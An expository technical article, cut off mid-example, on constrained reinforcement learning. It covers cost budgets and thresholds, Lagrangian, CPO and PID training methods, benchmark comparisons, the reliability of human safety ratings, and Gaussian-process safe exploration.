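# Numeric cost signals in constrained reinforcement learning and the limits of human safety scores

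## Costs, budgets and the forms of safety feedback

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, to do a task well while keeping a measure of danger under a limit. They build on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in a *state* and picks an *action*, which leads to a new state and earns a number, the *reward*. For a delivery robot, the state could be its position, the positions of the people around it and the parcels it carries, and the actions could be turning, speeding up and stopping. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its *policy*. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trajectory*, and a stretch of a trajectory is a *segment*. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward per run.

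This set-up does not account for safety. If a robot earns a point per parcel and nothing else counts, it scores better by brushing past people in a corridor whenever that saves time. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the *cost*, which is higher the more unsafe an action is in a given state.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The usual reference is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, which its publisher, Routledge, presents as a study of one controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. One chapter works through the control of a queue. Twenty years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model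 as the common standard for safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without doing harm on the way. They trained their agents on this version of it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

For the delivery robot, one run is a round through an office building, with a step every second. The policy is π, τ is a trajectory it produces, and T is the last step of the round. The reward r_t is 1 in any second when the robot hands over a parcel and 0 otherwise. The cost c_t is 1 in any second when the robot moves within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. 𝔼 is the average over many rounds, which vary because people walk about unpredictably and the policy itself may involve chance. The limit d is the *budget*. With d = 5, the best policy delivers the most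 parcels among all policies that average at most five seconds per round within half a metre of a person.

The budget limits only the average, so a policy with no contact in nine rounds and fifty seconds of contact in a tenth still meets it, at an average of five seconds per round. Many papers also discount reward and cost, multiplying them by a factor that shrinks with each later step. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own budget.

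### Why the cost stands apart from the reward

The obvious alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight and train on the difference. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, explains the trouble with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version the designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. (The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, the device behind most of the training methods.)

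Ray and colleagues argue that choosing a better penalty is not a simple fix, because nobody can check before training which penalty weight corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a weight produces an unsafe agent, and with too large a weight the agent may learn nothing. A fixed weight also does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training, even if the finished policy is safe.

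A fixed weight on cost also cannot always single out the policy that a budget would select. Suppose a shortcut through a busy lobby gains the delivery robot 3 extra points of reward per round and adds 2 units of cost. With any weight below 1.5, the best policy always takes the shortcut, and with any weight above 1.5, it never does. A budget with room for an average of one more unit of cost per round would allow the shortcut on half of the rounds. At a weight of exactly 1.5, that policy scores the same as taking the shortcut at any other frequency.

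Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a stronger version for the small problem of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x under a limit between 0 and 1. Any weight below 1 gives the answer that ignores the limit, and any weight above 1 drives sin x to zero, which gives the worst possible value of the objective. At a weight of exactly 1, these two extremes tie, and the right answer, which lies between them, is still not a solution of the weighted problem. The proof depends on the problem being non-convex, which roughly means that blends of two solutions can be worse than the solutions themselves. The right weight does exist for convex problems, including a textbook CMDP with finitely many states when policies can randomize, but this guarantee doesn't carry over to policies built from neural networks.

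Even when a good weight exists, someone has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to reach a set level of sparsity (the share of its parameters equal to zero). Searching over weights took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. Their last argument, perhaps the most important for safety, is about accountability. Outsiders can check a stated limit and see when someone loosens it. Lowering a weight also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

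They do not extend the argument to soft preferences, where the designer wants a trade-off, or to penalties that apply only to the part of the cost above the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this second kind typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient grows without bound, and large coefficients can make training noisy and the agent overcautious.

Safety requirements also tend to have what Ray and colleagues call a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. For example, a robot that keeps two metres from everyone gains little safety by keeping four. A cost limit expresses this directly, whereas a weighted sum of reward and cost still rewards every further reduction in cost.

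### A budget on the total and a threshold at every step

A budget is only one way to set a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven, and the main division among them is between limits on a total and limits on each single step. The strict form of a step limit is a *threshold* ξ that the cost must respect every time:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi \quad\text{at every step } t, \text{ with probability } 1$$

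When a limit applies at each step, a robot cannot make up for passing too close by keeping its distance later. Researchers use this form where one bad step may be irreversible, as in planetary exploration or medical treatment. The threshold can also change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

Some formulations lie in between. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected future cost after every sequence of events the agent can reach. Once the robot enters the crowded lobby, the expected cost of the rest of its round must stay within the limit, however rarely it goes there. An ordinary budget can allow a policy that behaves terribly in the lobby if the robot seldom enters it. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of work that limits the highest cost instead of the sum.

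When the cost is only ever 0 or 1, budgets and thresholds are more closely related than they look, because the probability that a run contains any unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to link the two kinds of limit. A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees that, in the long run, at most one round in twenty contains any close contact.

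Work on thresholds often uses a *safety value* that must stay high instead of a cost that must stay low. For the robot, this could be the distance to the closest person, with a threshold of half a metre. Subtracting the threshold from the distance gives a number that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. Wachi and colleagues point out that negating such a function gives a cost with a threshold of zero.

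The conversion is harmless for a threshold but can be a serious mistake for a budget. If the cost is half a metre minus the distance, every second in an empty corridor has a negative cost, and the robot can accumulate enough of these to offset the cost of a collision. The usual remedy is to set negative costs to zero. Wachi and colleagues restrict costs to the range from 0 to 1, and their theoretical results rely on costs not being negative.

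### Where the number comes from

In Safety Gym, the simulator supplies the cost. It tracks the position of every object as a robot crosses a cluttered floor, and returns 1 when the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase or entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. On a real robot, the cost can come from a sensor, such as a laser rangefinder that measures the distance to the closest person. An engineer can also write a formula for the cost. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use driving to show how hard that can be. Travel time is an easy reward to specify, but a cost for unsafe driving has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and the behavior of all other road users, and people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

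The fourth source is a person who watches the agent's behavior and judges it. Chirra and colleagues use *evaluator* for any human or machine that supplies the feedback.

The standard objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that a good cost is hard to write. A designer who can get the reward wrong can get the cost wrong too, so the method may only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning a reward from human data work for costs as well. They also conjecture that costs are easier to learn and reuse, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building or carrying. The answer is reasonable, but it assumes that people can provide data good enough to learn a cost from.

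People can give safety feedback in several forms. In a *rating*, the evaluator watches a ten-second clip of the robot and gives it, say, 4 out of 5 for danger. In a *comparison*, the evaluator watches two clips and picks the one where the robot behaved more safely. With a *binary label*, the evaluator only marks a clip as safe or unsafe. For clips that contain both safe and unsafe moments, Chirra and colleagues have the evaluator mark the clip unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

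These forms of feedback carry different information. A comparison ranks two clips but doesn't show where the line between safe and unsafe falls, since both robots may have behaved well or both dangerously. A binary label shows which side of that line a clip is on, but not how far from it. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, illustrate the loss with a safety value that varies linearly across states. If one cluster of states is labelled "safe" and another "unsafe", the boundary could lie anywhere in the gap between them. With numbers for the same states, a learner can fit the linear function and locate the boundary within a narrow band, even though the numbers in the illustration are noisy and the labels are not. This advantage holds only if the errors average out around the true value, which is reasonable to expect of a decent sensor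 but much less obvious for a person.

Ratings are poorly suited to being added up in a budget. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that the steps on a scale from worse to better may be unequal in size, so even a mean has no clear meaning. A budget requires more of the scale than a mean does, because it treats two clips rated 2 as exactly as bad as one clip rated 4 and needs a zero that stands for no danger. Few raters have considered either requirement. A threshold requires less, because it only matters which side of one line each rating falls on.

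Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), however, accept the common practice of treating scales with five or more points as evenly spaced, because the results may still be unbiased (*On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*).

### Measuring whether people agree

Most human judgments of safety have no true value to check them against, so researchers measure agreement instead, either between different people (*inter-rater reliability*) or between one person's earlier and later judgments of the same item (*intra-rater reliability*). High agreement does not show that the judgments are correct, because all the raters may overlook the same hazard.

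The share of items on which two raters agree is a poor measure, because some agreement comes about by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

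The correction can make kappa low despite high agreement when one category is rare, as unsafe behavior usually is. Suppose two raters label 100 clips and agree on 92. If each rater calls half of the clips unsafe, kappa is 0.84. If each calls only five unsafe, they would agree on about 90 by chance, and kappa falls to 0.16. Geijer and colleagues discuss this "kappa paradox" and conclude that kappa values from different studies can be compared only very broadly.

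*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing data and with any type of scale. On a numeric scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts for more than one between 4 and 5. Alpha cannot distinguish a rater who is always harsher from raters who differ at random.

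The *intraclass correlation* estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items, from none of it at 0 to all of it at 1. It has several versions, which can give very different results. Suppose one rater gives three clips danger scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The "consistency" version ignores the constant gap and gives 1, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it and gives 0.33. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency value above the agreement value reveals a systematic difference between raters. That difference matters for a cost budget. Both raters rank the clips in the same order, but if the total is limited to 10, the clips pass with the first rater's total of 6 and fail with the second's total of 12. Some versions measure the reliability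 of a single rater, and others measure that of the average of several raters, which is usually higher.

These statistics cannot be compared with each other, even though they all put perfect agreement at 1. Ten Hove and colleagues showed this by computing 20 agreement statistics on four data sets. On one set, which treats the left and right eyes of 7,477 people as two raters of eyesight, kappa was 0.60, the intraclass correlation 0.70 and alpha 0.71. On another, an artificial set in which four raters judge the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the values ranged from 0.04 to 0.92, or from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement by the customary labels. The statistics define disagreement and allow for chance in different ways, so a kappa of 0.5 in one study and an alpha of 0.6 in another do not show which group of raters agreed more. A fair test of ratings against comparisons or labels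 needs the same items and a measure that means the same thing for each.

Such tests matter because budgets and thresholds need numbers, and several researchers doubt that people are a good source of them. Bennett and colleagues call binary feedback more natural for humans to give, and Chirra and colleagues add that people are less consistent when they give numeric feedback. How far is that true, and how much does it affect an agent whose limits depend on those numbers?

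## How training enforces a limit on a numeric cost

Most methods that train an agent under a budget use the adjustable fine from the self-driving car example. The fine per unit of cost, called the Lagrange multiplier λ, rises while the agent's average cost exceeds the budget and falls while the average is below it.

### The Lagrangian method

Let J(π) and J_C(π) be the average total reward and cost per run of a policy π, and d the budget. The Lagrangian method swaps the constrained problem for one without a constraint:

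$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

Both problems have the same solution. If a policy is over the budget, J_C(π) − d is positive, so increasing λ can make the expression in the brackets arbitrarily low, and the policy cannot be the maximum. If a policy is within the budget, increasing λ never lowers the expression, so the minimum is at λ = 0, where only the reward J(π) is left. The solution is therefore the policy with the most reward among those within the budget.

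Nobody can solve this directly for a neural network, so training alternates between two small updates. One changes the policy's parameters θ:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta J-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta J_C\big)$$

Here ∇J is the direction in parameter space that increases reward fastest, ∇J_C is the same for cost, and η is the step size. The other update changes the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+K\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

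Ĵ_C is the average cost per run in the latest batch of experience, and K sets how fast the price moves.

The cost numbers enter at two points. The first is the policy update, which needs to know which actions lead to more cost than others. A standard result expresses the direction of the update through *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that state:

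$$\nabla_\theta J-\lambda\nabla_\theta J_C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big(A_r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda A_c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

A_r and A_c are the action's advantages in total later reward and total later cost, and the gradient of log π is the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose the delivery robot comes up behind a person in a corridor, and squeezing past would gain 0.3 points of reward and add 2 units of cost over the rest of the round. At λ = 0.1, the net gain is 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, so training makes squeezing past more likely. At λ = 0.2, the net gain is 0.3 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1, so training makes it less likely.

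The second point is the gap to the budget, Ĵ_C − d, which depends on the total cost. Adding the same small amount to the cost of every step in a fixed-length run would not change the comparison between actions, but it would raise the total and push λ up.

The gap and the advantages are both estimates. For the two simpler robots in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 runs, per update, so the measured gap depends partly on chance. The advantages come from a second neural network, a *critic*, which predicts the future cost from a given state. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined score would be out of date whenever λ changed quickly. They also divide the policy update by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise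 make the updates so large that learning becomes unstable.

### Two policies and a budget of 25

Suppose an agent has only two policies. Policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40, policy B earns 6 at a cost of 10, and the budget is 25. A alone exceeds the budget, and B alone leaves 15 units unused. If the agent uses A on a fraction p of its runs and B on the rest, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is 10 + 30p. The cost reaches 25 at p = ½, so the best strategy is to choose A or B at random with equal probability before each run, which earns 8 on average.

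The matching price is the one at which A and B are equally attractive:

$$10-40\lambda=6-10\lambda\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\tfrac{4}{30}\approx0.13$$

The better-scoring policy changes from A to B as the multiplier rises past 4/30. The agent would also gain 4/30 in reward from one more unit of budget. With a budget of 26, it could use A on 16 runs in 30 and B on the rest, for an average reward of 8.13.

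Training can find this value of λ by starting from λ = 0 with K = 0.002. Policy A looks better at first, so the measured cost is 40, the gap is 15 and each update adds 0.03 to λ. After five updates λ is 0.15, and B looks better. The gap is now −15, so λ drops to 0.12, and A looks better again. Training then keeps alternating between A and B, with λ on either side of 0.13 and an average cost of 25. The average over these rounds is the right mixture, but in any single round the agent is well over or well under the budget.

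A neural network changes gradually and can learn to randomize, so it need not flip between two extremes like this. The example still shows two weaknesses of the method. The agent exceeds the limit on every round until λ is high enough, and afterwards the cost tends to swing around the limit instead of settling on it. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which makes the first problem worse.

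The example also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the correct multiplier on the cost rises to 1.33. With the same K, training then takes 45 updates to reach that value instead of five, and the agent's cost stays at 40 throughout. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. In one of the simpler Safety Gym tasks, this made the learning curves nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

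### Three ways to carry out the updates

**PPO-Lagrangian** combines the basic Lagrangian method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Ray and colleagues built it for Safety Gym, along with a version based on TRPO, an older related algorithm. The small updates keep learning stable, but they don't stop the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost, from adjusting slowly and oscillating.

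**Constrained policy optimization (CPO)** is an attempt to stay within the budget at every update and not only at the end. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, do without a price that carries over from one update to the next. Each update from the current policy π_k instead solves a small constrained problem of its own:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

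The first constraint limits the new policy's predicted cost, which is the current policy's cost plus the expected change. The prediction uses states that the current policy visits, but a very different policy would visit other states. The second constraint therefore keeps the new policy close to the current one, measured by the average KL divergence between their action distributions.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one such update can overshoot:

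$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's choices in any single state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the guarantee permits an excess of about 1,400. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing in this case. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps a policy within the budget if it starts there, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small to be practical.

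**PID control** keeps the price and changes how it moves. In the plain method, λ is in effect a running sum of past gaps, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is over the budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost is back at the limit, λ is at its peak and pushes the cost far below it. Engineers know this behavior from thermostats and cruise controls that react only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues borrow the usual remedy from them:

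$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the current gap, I is the running sum of gaps (never below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. When the gap shrinks from 15 to 5, the first term immediately shrinks by two thirds, while the running sum keeps growing. The last term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost starts to rise, which can happen before the cost reaches the budget. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the same as the plain method.

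Stooke and colleagues saw the cost swing or slowly overshoot its limit in most Safety Gym tasks with the plain Lagrangian method. Adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training in all four tasks they studied closely, over a wide range of settings. Raising the integral gain K_I alone also removed the swings, but it made the Lagrange multiplier jump between extremes from update to update, and the agent earned less reward.

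Researchers are still working on this problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with another technique from control engineering and reports a shorter lag and fewer violations. *CSPO* also aims to bring the cost back to the limit faster and with fewer swings.

### Limits on something other than the average

The coin-tossing agent meets its budget of 25 on average, even though half of its runs have a cost of 40. This may be fine if the cost measures wear on a gearbox, since only the long-run total matters. But if it measures seconds spent too close to pedestrians, the low-cost runs do nothing to protect the people in the high-cost runs.

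Ray and colleagues name two ways to limit the bad runs directly. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some level. A limit on the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, applies to the average cost of the worst runs, for instance the worst 10%. The strictest version requires every run to stay within the budget with probability 1. Applied to policies A and B, and assuming that every run of A costs exactly 40 and every run of B exactly 10, the rules give these results:

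| Rule | Largest share of runs on A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 50% | 8.0 |
| At most 10% of runs cost more than 25 | 10% | 6.4 |
| Worst 10% of runs average at most 25 | 5% | 6.2 |
| Every run costs at most 25 | 0% | 6.0 |

The CVaR rule is stricter than the chance constraint here because it also depends on how far the bad runs exceed the limit. If A had a cost of 400 per run, the chance constraint would still allow it on one run in ten.

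A per-step limit differs from all four rules because it caps the cost of each step separately. If each unit of cost is one second spent too close to a person, a limit that forbids any such second rules out both A and B, since even B has ten of them per run. Unlike this limit, an average budget lets good steps make up for a bad step and good runs make up for a bad run. If cost comes in degrees, however, a per-step limit doesn't restrict how long the agent may stay just below it.

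Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on every run's total cost can be turned into a limit on every step by tracking the remaining budget. If a run has a budget of 5 and has used 3, the next step may cost at most 2. The run stays within its budget if and only if no step costs more than what remains. *Saute RL* (2022) uses this idea in training by adding the remaining budget to what the agent observes, so that the agent can take more risks early in a run and fewer once little budget is left.

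Its experiments also show how much an average can hide. In a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the researchers recorded the cost of every run during training:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Exceeded by 1 run in 10 | Exceeded by 1 run in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Plain Lagrangian (TRPO) | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
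| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Among the three methods that limit average cost, PID control had the lowest average. It also had the highest cost in extreme runs, higher than with no constraint. The two methods that target bad runs removed nearly all of the cost with little loss of reward. These results cover one task and come from the paper that introduced Sauté, which did much worse in later tests by other researchers.

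Wachi and colleagues note that stricter rules usually reduce reward. They also note that methods that limit total cost mostly aim for a safe policy at the end of training, while methods that limit cost at each step more often try to guarantee safety during training as well. Guaranteeing safety during training is harder when the safety value is unknown and the agent has to learn it from noisy measurements.

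### What the benchmarks found

Safety Gym gave researchers the first widely shared test of these methods. Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on 18 tasks, which combine three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, the budget was 25, and they repeated each training three times with different random seeds. They scored the results relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost:

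| Method | Reward | Cost above the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% of the excess cost but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. On the Doggo tasks they earned almost no reward, although PPO could make the robot walk. CPO kept most of its reward but stayed over the budget in nearly every task. This contradicted the original CPO experiments, and Ray and colleagues (who include CPO's first author) attribute the difference to approximation errors that show up in harder tasks. More recent experiments in *SteinGate* (2026) support the finding, with CPO's cost staying near or above the limit for long stretches of training.

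Cost during training was high for every method. PPO-Lagrangian's cost per step, averaged over all of training, was still about a quarter of PPO's. Ray and colleagues see this as a basic limit of algorithms that don't retain old experience, since their agents must keep having accidents to learn to avoid them.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tests agents in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the image on the screen. It has six tasks at three levels of difficulty. In Remedy Rush, for example, the agent collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up harmful ones, and in Precipice Plunge it climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for injuries from falls. Each training run took 500 million steps, with five seeds per method.

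PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the budget but kept drifting over it as λ rose and fell, and it often earned the least reward. PID control met the budget consistently and usually earned more. On the easiest level of Remedy Rush, plain PPO scored 50.8 at a cost of 52.4, PPO-Lagrangian 36.4 at a cost of 5.3, and the PID version 38.2 at a cost of 4.9. These results favor PID more strongly than those in *Saute RL*, which reports no significant difference between PID and the plain Lagrangian method even after much tuning.

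HASARD also includes a direct test of the fixed penalty that constrained methods are meant to replace. Tomilin and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 on the easiest level of every task. Two of the tasks show the range of results:

| Weight on cost | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Precipice Plunge: reward | Precipice Plunge: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
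| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | 609.7 | 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 441.6 | 399.1 |
| 1.0 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 196.9 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 203.5 | 1.2 |

In Remedy Rush, cost and reward both fall as the weight increases, and at a weight of 2.0 the agent collects nothing. In Precipice Plunge, the cost hardly changes between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then drops from 399 to 2 at the next weight. None of the four weights would give a designer a cost of about 50 there, and a weight that suits one task is a poor guide to the weight another task needs. The table is useful only for comparing weights with each other, because a weight of 1.0 gives a reward of 18.3 in Remedy Rush here but 28.2 in the main experiments.

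A fixed weight can still do very well by luck. In the main experiments, a weight of 1.0 beat every other method that met the budget on the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, with a reward of 237.7 at a cost of 0.7. The PID version earned a reward of 231.5 at a cost of 43.9. The budget allowed more injury than the task required, and the constrained method was not trained to reduce cost below the budget.

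Tomilin and colleagues also tried a budget of zero, where a single violation ends the run or wipes out most of its progress. PPO-Lagrangian became so cautious that it earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, Precipice Plunge, the agent learned to climb down without any damaging falls.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *CRAX*, a benchmark that makes large experiments practical by running the physics simulation on GPUs. They trained seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight robot tasks at three levels each, with ten seeds per task and a cost budget of 25. They counted a final policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test runs was below the budget.

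| Method | How it treats cost | Safe in | Best safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjustable price | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | small policy steps with a bounded expected cost | 83% | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | price under PID control | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows while the agent is over the budget | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | a step for reward when within the budget, otherwise a step against cost | 58% | 3 |
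| Fixed penalty | weight of 1 on cost | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté (PPO version) | remaining budget added to the observation | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

No method is best on both safety and reward. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in every task on the two harder levels but never had the best reward there. PID control was safe less often than the plain method, the reverse of the HASARD result. This may be partly because CRAX's main score covers only the finished policy, while PID control was designed to reduce violations during training. Sauté in theory keeps every run within the budget, but only if training finds a policy that obeys that rule, and it exceeded the budget even on average in three quarters of the tasks.

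Tuning matters about as much as the choice of method. On one task, lowering PPO's own limit on step size from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Safety depended much less on such settings, and the cost stayed near the budget in most configurations of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three seeds, as in the Safety Gym study, and 22% with five. Small differences between methods in the older results therefore mean little, but the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is far too large and consistent to be chance.

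The newest comparison, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), tests a new method against five older ones, including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and P3O, on four navigation tasks with five seeds. It scores methods by the share of runs that break the constraint, which is a better measure where each run matters. On two of the tasks, the new method broke the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of runs and earned rewards close to those of the best older method. On a third, with a racing car, staying safe reduced its reward. These results come from the method's own developers and cover only a few tasks, so they are weaker evidence of its general ranking than the CRAX figures are for the older methods.

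### An exact cost at every step

All of these tests rely on a simulator that computes the cost exactly and reports it at every step. Doom, for example, tracks the agent's health, so a cost equal to the health lost is never wrong or late, and the same fall always produces the same cost. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a training method keeps a given cost within its limit, but not how the method behaves when the cost is wrong.

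Even an exact cost depends on human judgment. In a HASARD task called Detonator's Dilemma, the agent blows up barrels while bystanders walk around, and the cost of a step is the number of bystanders killed plus 0.04 times the health the agent loses. Killing one bystander counts as much as losing 25 points of health, so losing all 100 starting points costs the same as killing four bystanders. The Lagrangian method leaves these weights unchanged, so the agent learns to trade one harm for the other at this rate whenever doing so earns more reward.

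The methods also need a very large number of costs. A training run in CRAX lasts 500 million steps. A person who scored one step per second, day and night, would need almost sixteen years to supply the costs for one run. Even the 10 million steps that Ray and colleagues used for their simplest robots would take almost four months. A human evaluator can therefore judge only a small sample of the agent's behavior, and a trained cost model has to supply the remaining costs.

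## Guarantees when the safety value must be learned from noisy measurements

Safety Gym agents have accidents while learning to avoid them, which would be unacceptable for a real robot beside a staircase. Another line of research therefore tries to keep every step safe, with high probability, while the agent is still learning which states are safe. These methods require the safety value to meet a threshold at each step instead of limiting the total cost. The agent gets a noisy measurement of the safety value at each state it visits, and uses these measurements to predict the values of states it has not visited.

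An agent cannot guarantee safety while learning the safety value from noisy measurements unless it has some prior knowledge. Most of the methods assume that similar states have similar safety values, because otherwise the agent could not use measurements in one state to predict the safety of its neighbors. They also assume that the designer can name at least one safe state or action in advance, because otherwise the agent's first step could do damage.

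### Predicting the safety of unvisited states

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a building with polished floors. Its safety value is now the floor's grip at each spot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot needs a grip of at least 0.5 to brake in time. It can measure grip only where it stands, from how much its wheels slip, and each reading is slightly off.

The usual tool for this problem is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, which here means over possible maps of the building's grip. The designer chooses a *kernel* k(s, s′), the covariance between the grip at two spots. It is usually high for close spots and falls towards zero with distance. After t readings, collected in the list y_t, the updated distribution (the *posterior*) has this mean and variance at any spot s:

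$$\mu_t(s)=\mathbf k_t(s)^\top(\mathbf K_t+\sigma^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(s)=k(s,s)-\mathbf k_t(s)^\top(\mathbf K_t+\sigma^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k_t(s)$$

Here **k**_t(s) lists the covariances between s and the measured spots, **K**_t contains the covariances among the measured spots, **I** is the identity matrix, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The formula assumes a mean of zero before any readings. A different starting mean must be subtracted from the readings and added back at the end. The mean μ_t(s) is the best guess at the grip, and the standard deviation σ_t(s) is small near measured spots and larger farther away.

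A spot counts as safe only if even a pessimistic guess is above the threshold h:

$$\mu_t(s)-\beta\,\sigma_t(s)\ge h$$

The multiplier β sets how pessimistic the guess is. Let β be 2, and suppose that before any readings the robot's model puts the grip everywhere at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lower limit is then 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, so no spot passes, and the robot can't move unless someone tells it that its starting spot is safe. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and that the correlation between two spots d metres apart is exp(−d²/8). The robot measures a grip of 0.80 at its starting spot and considers two others in the same direction:

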